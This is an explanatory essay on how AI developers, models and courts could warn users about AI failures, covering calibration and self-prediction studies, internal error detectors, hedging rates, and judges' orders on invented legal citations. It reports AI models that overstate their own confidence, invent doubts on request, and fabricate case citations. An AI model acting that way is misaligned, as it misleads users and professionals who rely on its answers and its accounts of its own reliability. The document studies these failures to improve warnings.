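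The same variety of uses makes a complete list of failures impossible, but a short list would still help. OpenAI has already collected real conversations in which users reported errors. It could sort these into candidate regions and test each region on new questions, since flagged conversations alone can't show how often the model fails.

Guidance expires when the model changes, but a page with five dated warnings would take less work to maintain than the far more complicated documents developers already keep current. Anthropic wrote a prompting guide specific to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI added six entries to the change log of its Astra card within four weeks of publishing the card, including a correction to the scores on a health test.

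Liability probably matters too. Gans, whose model of uneven AI appeared earlier, sums up the usual notice as "don't blame us if this isn't reliable" and points out that it doesn't explain how to check. In the Copilot terms that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. The company has since confirmed that the wording needs to change, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. By November 2026, Microsoft was recommending Copilot for research, studying and analysing files in its transparency note. Users can't follow a warning against most of the uses the company recommends.

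A company's lawyers might also worry that users will take a specific list as a promise that everything else works. This concern is reasonable because people readily generalise from a few answers. The developer can keep the general notice alongside the list and say how much the list covers, for example that the five listed regions contained 40 percent of the errors found in testing.

No company gives marketing as a reason for not publishing a list of weak tasks, but such a list would clash with a launch post, and a developer that published one alone might look worse than competitors that didn't. A common format for all developers would reduce that disadvantage. Publishing a list might also bring the company some benefit, since nearly half of the students in Bo and colleagues' study were disappointed with the tutor, many because of its errors.

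Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a different reason when GPT-5 was new. He said OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check answers until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", according to The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*. By that standard, a model that was more reliable than experts in 99 fields out of 100 would carry the same notice for all of them. Telling users which field was the exception would help them more.

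### Choose the form of the warning

A specific warning is useful mainly because it lets users focus their checking where the errors are. In the earlier example, even the better model was over four times as likely to be wrong in its weak region as on average, but knowing this helps users only if they can recognise that region.

A developer can describe the risk by task, such as converting doses, or by type of answer, such as any reply that contains a quotation. A warning about a task can stop someone from asking, but only if they recognise that their request fits the description, which Stringham and colleagues' participants often failed to do. Users can easily see that a reply contains a quotation, whatever they asked, so warnings by type of answer suit errors that users can catch by looking something up. Warnings by task are better when right and wrong answers look the same, as with a number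 of millilitres.

Developers also have to decide when to show the guidance. A message at sign-up reaches everybody once, often long before they need it, and will soon describe an older model. A message at the moment of use can be short and current, but it has to appear rarely enough that people still read it. Showing it at the right time also requires software that recognises risky requests. Microsoft says Copilot already filters each request for harmful content, then decides whether it needs a web search and which model should answer. A similar step could attach a warning. The warning wouldn't guarantee better decisions, since on-screen advice didn't improve accuracy in Mozannar and colleagues' exam study.

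### Rewrite a vague notice

"Check important info" could remain under the chat box, with a link to a page of specific warnings. One of them might read as follows, with an invented model and invented figures:

> **Counting objects in photographs.** We tested Model X at high effort on 1 December 2026. It miscounted the objects in 60 of 200 photographs with more than ten objects, and in 6 of 200 with ten or fewer. If the number matters, we recommend counting the objects yourself. This warning does not apply to reading printed numbers in a photograph, where the model was wrong in 3 of 200 tests. We will repeat the test by 1 February 2027, or sooner if the model changes. You can download the photographs we used.

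A user can tell from this whether a question is risky. Someone counting 40 chairs should check the answer, while someone counting four has little to worry about. The case just outside the region, reading printed numbers, is included so that people don't distrust the model with every photograph. The error ratio inside the region is 60/140, or about 0.43, which is high enough to justify checking the answer but not necessarily avoiding the task.

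Outsiders can also test the claim. If a hospital tried the model on 40 new photographs, as in the retest of dose conversions, it would expect about 12 wrong counts. Five or fewer errors would suggest that the model had improved, or that the hospital's photographs were easier than the developer's.

The full text is too long to show in a chat. When someone uploads a photograph and asks for a count, the product could display only "Counts above ten are often wrong. Please count again yourself", with a link to the rest. Microsoft warns in its design advice that measures against overreliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with a product's actual users. The developer could randomly show some users this specific warning and others only the standing warning, then compare how many wrong counts each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. The test should include photographs with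 few objects and photographs of printed numbers, where a good warning would not change people's behaviour.

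## Have the model flag its own likely failures

A list of failure patterns helps only users who notice that their question fits one of them. If an assistant could identify the questions it was likely to get wrong, it could warn users when they asked one, and nobody would need to write the list, teach it to users or update it after each release. But the warning would come from the same model as the answer, so it could be wrong too.

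### Three kinds of warning

An assistant could warn users about a whole domain, for example that it often miscounts objects in photographs, which would help them choose a tool before they start. But a model's training data ends before anyone has tested the finished model, so its statements about its own weak subjects probably come from text about older models. A developer could get around this by putting tested failure patterns in the system prompt. The model would then match questions to patterns, which participants in Stringham and colleagues' study often failed to do.

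An assistant could also warn users that it may get a particular question wrong before it answers. Researchers use the term "in-advance confidence" for the chance of success a model estimates before it tries a task. Such warnings matter most for agents, which may spend an hour on a job or send an email that nobody can take back.

Finally, an assistant could warn about an answer it has already given. By then it has more evidence, such as inconsistent steps in a calculation, and the user can learn from the warning which answers to check. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) uses one measure for warnings before, during and after a task, the estimated probability that the model will succeed given what it has seen so far, whether that is only the task description, a partial attempt or a complete solution.

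### Calibration and discriminatory power

Suppose a model tries 100 tasks, succeeds on 50, and puts its chance of success at 90 percent every time. It is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Lowering every estimate to 50 percent would make it perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence would match its actual success rate. But because every task would have the same estimate, users still couldn't tell which ones the model would fail.

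Suppose another model gives 95 percent for each task that it goes on to solve and 90 percent for each one that it fails. It is overconfident by 42.5 points, even more than the previous model, but it has perfect discriminatory power, meaning that its confidence completely separates the tasks it solves from those it fails. A user who spots the pattern can therefore avoid every failure. A maintainer can correct poor calibration by relabelling the estimates, but relabelling can't separate tasks to which the model gave the same number.

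The usual measure of discriminatory power is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen task that succeeded than about a randomly chosen task that failed, with a tie counting as half. A model that gives every task the same estimate scores 0.5, and a model that gives every success a higher estimate than every failure scores 1.

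The earlier failure region held 90 of the 1,000 questions and 40 of the model's 200 errors. Warning users about that region alone works about as well as a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.69, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A model's own warnings must do better than that to replace even one good failure pattern.

### Predicting success on programming tasks

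In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately tried to solve them. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

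Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at telling them apart. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker to the stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. Solving the task earned $1, failing cost $1, and declining earned nothing. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, while one that accepted only the tasks it would solve would earn $4.50 over the nine. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted, and the record stayed in the conversation.

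All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, although they became only slightly better at telling the contracts they would complete from those they would fail.

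The models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. A model may give slightly higher estimates of success to the tasks it can solve, but this doesn't help if every estimate is high enough for it to accept. If it becomes more cautious, it rejects the tasks with the lowest estimates, which it would fail more often. If it accepts 50 of 100 contracts and solves 30 of them, it earns $10, whereas accepting all 100 would earn nothing. Calibration therefore matters as well as discriminatory power when a model decides for itself whether to attempt a task.

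In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs, with up to 70 actions per task, and estimated their chance of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In the first few steps, the Sonnet models got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but they then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose faster on the tasks they would solve, so the gap widened at first and then narrowed as their confidence on the other tasks caught up. Several regained some of this ability when the researchers asked them to review their finished answer. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

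A user who asks an agent whether a long job is going well may therefore get a less useful answer late in the job than at the start. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training agents to estimate, with each action, whether the whole task will succeed. It uses the final outcome as the target because a long task can be done well in many ways, which often makes it unclear whether a single step was correct.

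The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, but later models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models used only the descriptions of command-line tasks to estimate their chance of completing them. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, every model's estimates fell, but by less than its success rate.

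### Confidence is least reliable on hard tasks

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and state how likely their answers were to be right. Average confidence was 88 percent, but accuracy was 79 percent. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

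To vary the difficulty without changing the task, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years. The true probability came from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, but the true chance was 9.6 percent. One older model, Claude Haiku 3, gave roughly the same confidence however hard the question was. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task than the six ordinary chat models.

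Some of this effect arises whenever a model's confidence adjusts only partly to a question's difficulty. It still harms users, because the model warns them too rarely on hard questions, where most errors occur, and too often on easy ones.

On hard tasks, a model's confidence ratings can also become almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The models were right about 20 percent of the time whatever rating they gave. Human experts were also right about 20 percent of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered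 most predictable. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' predictions by following only the confident ones, but the models' ratings would not help it decide which of their predictions to trust.

Models can also misjudge their ability across a whole domain. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and chatbots estimated how many of 20 hand-drawn sketches they would identify, tried to identify them, and then estimated how many they had got right. Gemini expected about 10, got 0.93 right on average, and afterwards estimated 14.4. People also tended to be overconfident, but their second estimate was usually closer. For example, someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 might afterwards guess 16.

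The researchers collected these data over two years, using versions of Gemini that are now old. The chatbots may also have had no information indicating that their answers were wrong, as when a model mistakes a drawing of spectacles for a bicycle. This matters for current models because most of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined came from errors of visual perception.

Self-warnings seem to work better when the model lacks a fact than when it misreads its input. In the tests of knowledge cutoffs, for example, GPT-5 flagged its answers as guesses for nearly all the facts from after its cutoff.

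### Asking a model how it would behave

A user might also ask the model whether its answer would change if the question were worded differently. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) defines self-modeling as a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour. Its benchmark tests this ability by comparing what a model predicts about itself with what it does when the researchers run the prompt several times.

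In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school math problem. After researchers inserted a short misleading statement into the prompt, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten tries and Gemini in all ten. When the researchers showed each model the original and edited prompts and asked whether the edit would change its answer, both models said no.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about a programming task, where its prediction fit the usual solution better than its own. It put the chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions at 92 percent, because that was the standard approach, but only one of its five solutions did.

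A model whose answers rarely change can score well on such questions by always predicting no change. Zeng, Assis and Wang therefore subtract from the model's score the score of a simple rule that always gives the most common or average result. By that measure, current models have some skill at these predictions, but the most capable models are not always the best at them.

To train models to predict their own behaviour, the researchers built examples from about 100 datasets, recorded how each model behaved on them, and rewarded it for accurate predictions. Overall scores rose for three small open models, with some improvement on types of question they hadn't trained on.

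The evidence is mixed on whether these models learned to inspect their own workings. A model that can do so should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. A Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, though a second pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. The gains may come mostly from learning how language models in general behave.

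This means that a different model from the one that wrote an answer could warn users about likely errors in it, and may do so better. It also means that users who want to know whether rewording a question would change the answer should reword it and ask again in a new conversation, which takes less than a minute.

### Detectors that read internal signals

A model's stated confidence may leave out information that its internal numbers contain. When a model generates an answer, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. It also calculates hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A separate program can use these numbers to estimate whether the answer is right.

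Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built such a detector, named Gnosis. It works in three steps:

1. It records the hidden states and the attention patterns, which show how strongly each word in the text influences the processing of the others.
2. It compresses these records to a fixed size, so that a long answer takes hardly more work than a short one.
3. A small network turns the compressed records into a probability that the answer is correct.

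The researchers trained only this small network, not the language model. Across four open models, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.82 on academic questions. On trivia, a method that used only the word probabilities scored 0.64 to 0.79.

A detector trained on the smallest model also worked almost as well on larger models from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro, just by reading the answers, judged the mathematics answers of the largest model tested (20 billion parameters) better than Gnosis did, scoring 0.92 against 0.85. But asking a large model to judge every answer takes much more computation than running a small detector.

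Some signs of a likely failure appear before the model gives its answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the hidden states at the first step of a small model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. The second paper also found that simple surface features predicted success about as well across different questions, so such detectors may partly be detecting how hard each question is.

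*HARISSA* (2026) separates these two possibilities. A program given only the wording of each question could predict a model's errors fairly well on a set of reasoning puzzles (0.74), but hardly at all on medical exam questions (0.53). Whether the model got a medical question right depended on whether it had learned the fact, which the wording didn't indicate. This also suggests that failure maps have a limit. If nothing in the question distinguishes the facts a model lacks, a doctor can't use a failure pattern to anticipate those errors, and only a signal from inside the model could help. *HARISSA* ended up generating every answer first and then checking it, because the hidden states after an answer reflect both the question and the answer.

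All these results come from small or medium-sized open models. Only the developers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can read those models' hidden states, so only they could test whether a detector works as well on them or show its warnings in a chat. A strong model makes fewer errors to train a detector on, and its remaining errors may look more like its right answers.

### What users learn from the wording

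Even a good internal signal doesn't help people who never see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. In this part of the study, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

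People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal word probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers call the difference in calibration the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. They chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so both gaps could differ in ordinary use.

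Another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in the answers closely matched the certainty expressed in the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers had requested each wording regardless of the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the judgements where the wording matched that confidence. Both gaps narrowed in this subset. The result is a simulation, because nobody used an assistant that chose its own wording, but it suggests that a short phrase can convey useful information if it reflects a good signal.

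However, people's own answers did not become more accurate. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they replaced its answer with their own, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Mozannar and colleagues found something similar when they showed advice beside exam answers.

The experiment also shows why an answer's tone is a poor sign of whether it is likely to be wrong. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, it invented a reason for doubt by suggesting that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which even leading models largely failed to put their internal uncertainty into words accurately. Special instructions and training improved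 their accuracy in doing so.

### Hedging differs between providers

Current assistants sometimes hedge their answers by expressing doubt or offering alternatives. An AI judge read the failed answers from Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions and found hedging in 39 percent of those from Anthropic's models, 14 percent from Google's and 7 percent from OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates of 26, 10 and 6 percent, with the companies in the same order.

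Most wrong answers from all three companies' models came without any sign of doubt. A user who switches from Claude to ChatGPT should trust a confident tone even less.

Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's warnings are the most useful. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The first hedges on 39 of its wrong answers and 270 (30 percent) of its right ones. Only 13 percent of its hedged answers are wrong, barely more than its overall error rate of 10 percent. The second hedges on seven wrong answers and five right ones, so more than half of its hedged answers are wrong. The second model's warnings are much more informative, although it gives none for 93 of its 100 errors.

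### Too many warnings

A developer can catch more errors by raising the confidence level below which the model warns users, but this also adds false alarms. The table shows how many of 1,000 answers would need a warning to catch 80 percent of the errors. It again assumes bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Warnings if 10% of answers are wrong | Warnings if 2% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
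| 0.60 | 80 on wrong answers, 617 on right ones | 16 on wrong answers, 672 on right ones |
| 0.75 | 80 on wrong answers, 410 on right ones | 16 on wrong answers, 446 on right ones |
| 0.95 | 80 on wrong answers, 62 on right ones | 16 on wrong answers, 67 on right ones |

Steyvers and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.75 from word probabilities. At that level, nearly half of all answers would carry a warning. If the model then improved until only 2 percent of its answers were wrong, 29 in 30 warnings would be false alarms, and users would have good reason to start ignoring them.

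Weak warnings can still be useful. Take the first column at 0.75 and the earlier task, which takes 60 minutes by hand and has a 5-minute check that misses 30 percent of errors. About 16 percent of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Checking an answer with a warning is worthwhile if an error would be worse than losing about 1.7 hours of work. Without a warning, the threshold is about four hours. The warning changes what the user should do only when the harm from an error falls between those limits. A wrong drug dose is above both, so the nurse should check with or without a warning.

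### Training that rewards guessing

Developers could train models to admit doubt more often, but common ways of scoring them discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 percent chance of being right does better by guessing. Kelly and colleagues' reliability test also gave no credit for declining to answer. Models declined to give a definite reply in only 4 percent of the answers marked wrong.

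A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is greater than

*k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, as in the net score that Anthropic reports, a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the penalty is nine points, it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. No single penalty suits everyone, because someone looking for ideas may want a guess that is 30 percent likely to be right, while a pharmacist would not.

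Overconfidence probably has causes besides scoring. Liu and colleagues also mention datasets with few examples of failure or doubt, and training on people's ratings of answers. They cite evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its judgement of them less accurate.

### Test the warnings before relying on them

A hospital could test its assistant's warnings by resending the 300 sample requests whose answers it has already graded, asking the assistant to mark each reply "sure" or "unsure", and grading the new replies. Suppose 15 replies are wrong, and nine of those are among the 40 marked "unsure". Then 22.5 percent of the "unsure" replies are wrong, compared with 2.3 percent of the others, and staff would do well to check every "unsure" reply. If only two of the 15 errors are among the 40, the label is no better than chance at identifying errors.

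With so few errors, the result is only a rough guide, but the six errors marked "sure" show that staff can't skip the check on a dangerous task. The hospital should look at those six separately. If several involve dose conversions, the hospital has found a failure region that the assistant does not flag, and staff still need a written warning about it.

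## Use court orders and professional rules to teach failure modes

Staff can read a warning and still ignore it. Professions can do more about that than developers can, because they have power over their members. A judge can describe a way chatbots fail, tell lawyers what to do about it, and punish those who don't comply. American judges have done this since 2023, mostly to stop lawyers from citing court decisions that a chatbot invented.

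The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers filed an AI-generated brief that cited seven decisions that didn't exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was attributed to a real judge, as Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a later ruling on the same problem. In June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and made false statements to the court.

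### Judge Starr's order as a lesson

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on generative AI on 30 May 2023, more than three weeks before that penalty. It applied to everyone who files documents in his court. He considered some uses suitable, such as drafting divorce forms and predicting questions at a hearing. "But legal briefing is not one of them," he wrote, as quoted by Texas Lawbook, because chatbots "make stuff up — even quotes and citations". He also worried about bias, since programmers don't swear an oath to set their prejudices aside, as lawyers do.

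Judge Starr required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. He would strike any filing from a party who hadn't supplied the certificate. Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?* explains that he would also hold lawyers responsible under Rule 11, the federal rule on what lawyers vouch for when they sign a filing.

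Starr's warning is better than most developers' notices. A reader learns which tasks are safe, which one isn't, what the errors look like, how to find them and what happens to anyone who doesn't check. Lawyers can also recognise a citation whatever the brief is about. Starr gave no error rate and no date for a new test, though he limited his description to the platforms "in their current states". The lesson about bias is weaker, because looking up a case won't show whether an argument is slanted.

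The timing of the certificate is also a weakness. A later wording of the order, quoted in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023), requires lawyers and people representing themselves to file the certificate when they first appear in the case. They are then making a promise about documents that haven't been written yet, and the promise may be months old by the time a lawyer is finishing a brief.

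### What other judges require

A judge in the Middle District of Florida moved the certificate to the end of every filing, where the signer has the citations in front of them. The signer must confirm that each authority is real and that the filing describes it accurately. Another form from the same district, *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence*, has filers acknowledge a duty to read every case they cite. Both forms cover invented cases and real cases that don't support the argument.

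Some judges ask only for disclosure. In Hawaii, Judge Leslie Kobayashi ordered anyone who prepares a document with generative AI to disclose that in the document, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. A county court in Georgia began requiring disclosure in October 2026, after a prosecutor was suspended from the state's supreme court over AI-drafted motions in a murder case (WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026)). Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check, but by itself it doesn't show the filer what to look for.

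Others nominally ban AI. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio prohibited all of it except for "information gathered from legal search engines", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). But legal search engines now include generative AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such research tools gave false information on 17 to 33 percent of queries. A lawyer who relies on the exception may think that everything from a legal database is safe, when only the text of the decisions is.

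In December 2026 a federal judge banned lawyers in her court from using chatbots to answer her questions during hearings, after she caught one doing it, as Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*. This narrower ban is easier to defend, since nobody can read a case while the judge waits for an answer.

Finally, some judges refer lawyers to duties they already have. One standing order in the Northern District of Illinois only requires AI users to comply with Rule 11, a similar rule on exchanging evidence, and other existing rules. A North Carolina judge's revised order requires disclosure when AI creates, alters or analyses evidence, but relies on existing duties when AI helps with research or drafting, according to the newsletter of RAILS (2026), a group that works on AI in legal services.

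### Why the Fifth Circuit declined a special rule

The most prominent court to rely on existing duties is the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It had drafted a rule much like Starr's, which would have required filers to certify that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the result. The court received 13 comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. Critics also called the draft ambiguous and feared that it would discourage useful work with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024).

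The Fifth Circuit's judges dropped the proposed rule and published a reminder instead. *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* states that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence. A general duty of accuracy doesn't go out of date, and it covers a chatbot's mistakes as well as a junior colleague's. But lawyers won't learn from it that chatbots can invent quotations.

In February 2026 the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court listed no invented cases, so checking only that each case existed would not have revealed the errors. Elrod, who wrote the opinion, noted that the problem now often takes this form and was getting worse.

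That doesn't prove that the court should have adopted the rule. Someone who doesn't open the cases might also sign a certificate without opening them. In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a judge, explains why she has issued no standing order and argues that compulsory disclosure or certification doesn't necessarily make filings more reliable. A certificate might still have helped in the Fifth Circuit's case. The lawyer didn't mention AI in her first reply to the court, but with a certificate she would have had to mention it or lie when she filed the brief.

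### How many courts have such rules

In February 2024, Law360 counted 23 standing orders, covering about 2 percent of more than 1,600 federal trial judges. By November 2025, hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders, rules or guidance, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

It is hard to say exactly how many courts have rules on AI as of late 2026. In June 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* listed 145 entries that required disclosure or verification, 357 that urged caution and five that prohibited AI. The list counts entries rather than courts and mixes standing rules with rulings in single cases, but it suggests that bans are rare and that advice to be careful is more common than a requirement to disclose or verify.

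Withdrawals are even harder to count. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The differences between courts have not narrowed much. In early 2026 the Texas Supreme Court was preparing to discuss a complete ban, while the Illinois Supreme Court's policy expressly permits AI (UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*). A lawyer who works in several courts has to learn each court's rules, and may remember what paperwork they require better than why they require it.

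### What professional bodies warn about

Professional bodies can reach everyone in a profession at once. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is advice that state regulators can follow or ignore. It sets no fixed amount of checking, because the amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill.

In England and Wales, senior judges have published guidance for their colleagues since 2023. In *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment, the High Court in London dealt with two cases together, one involving five invented decisions and the other citing 45 decisions, 18 of which didn't exist. The court concluded that guidance alone was not enough, asked leaders of the legal profession to take practical measures, and listed penalties up to contempt of court and referral to the police.

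For comparison, the table includes 2024 guidance from Ahpra, the agency that regulates health practitioners in Australia.

| Document | Failures it names | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr's order, 2023 | Invented quotations and citations, bias | Have a person check AI text against printed or database copies |
| ABA Opinion 512, 2024 | Invented decisions, wrong analysis, misleading arguments, missing precedents | Check as much as the tool and the task require |
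| Guidance for judges in England and Wales, October 2025 version | Invented cases, quotations and laws, factual errors, too much reliance on American law | Avoid chatbots for legal research, and check anything else |
| *Ayinde*, 2025 | Confident falsehoods, invented sources, false quotations from real sources | Check research against authoritative sources before using it |
| Ahpra guidance, 2024 | Few, as it refers practitioners to the product's own information | Learn the tool's limits, and check records that AI has written |

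Only the bar association warns about missing precedents, which are the hardest of these errors to notice. Ahpra's approach depends on developers describing their products' limits, but the makers of general assistants tell ordinary users little about those limits.

### Do the warnings still describe current models?

Invented citations have become rarer since *Mata*, but not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. In about 25 percent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models, the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. That rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model, from 2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12 percent chance of containing a false one at the lower rate and a 49 percent chance at the higher.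 Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

Current models also misuse real cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the list didn't include the right description, so the correct choice was "none". Six chatbot-style models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 percent of those items. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and none was its developer's strongest, so a lawyer using a better model at high reasoning effort may see fewer such errors.

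The broader advice is more outdated. In *Ayinde*, the court described free tools such as ChatGPT as incapable of reliable legal research. An assistant that searches for decisions and links to them differs from the one that misled the lawyers in *Mata*, though its user still has to open the links. Documents like these rarely include a review date, so readers can't tell which statements no longer hold.

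### Counting the cases

The best record of whether lawyers have learned is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed.

| Date | Decisions worldwide |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 |
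| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Among cases that involved American lawyers, Vaquill counted four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October. This rise doesn't show that three years of orders and fines have failed, because more lawyers use AI each year, opponents and judges have learned to look for its errors, and more people report cases to Charlotin. If lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted documents in 2025 as in 2024, and courts were three times as likely to notice and record an error, the count would rise fifteenfold, about as much as it did in the database, with no change in how careful lawyers were.

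Charlotin's count has fallen recently, however, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which would mean that the error became rarer without lawyers becoming more careful.

Some of this decline may disappear as late entries arrive. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of the older decisions were added later. If a quarter of the third-quarter decisions are still missing, the true number is about 500, which is higher than the first quarter's. The fourth quarter looks more like a real decline, since at its current pace it would end with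 about 200 cases. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so even a real decline would reflect how lawyers worked months earlier.

Documented cases are rare. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the software company Clio, compares about 955 American cases in the database with roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. This ratio isn't an error rate for AI, because most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI and nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

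### Lawyers who knew and still didn't check

Counts don't measure what lawyers know, and little research does so directly, apart from the survey of law students described earlier. Individual cases suggest that many lawyers know models invent cases but don't act on that knowledge. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the court not to cite another invented case, then cited one at the end of the next sentence.

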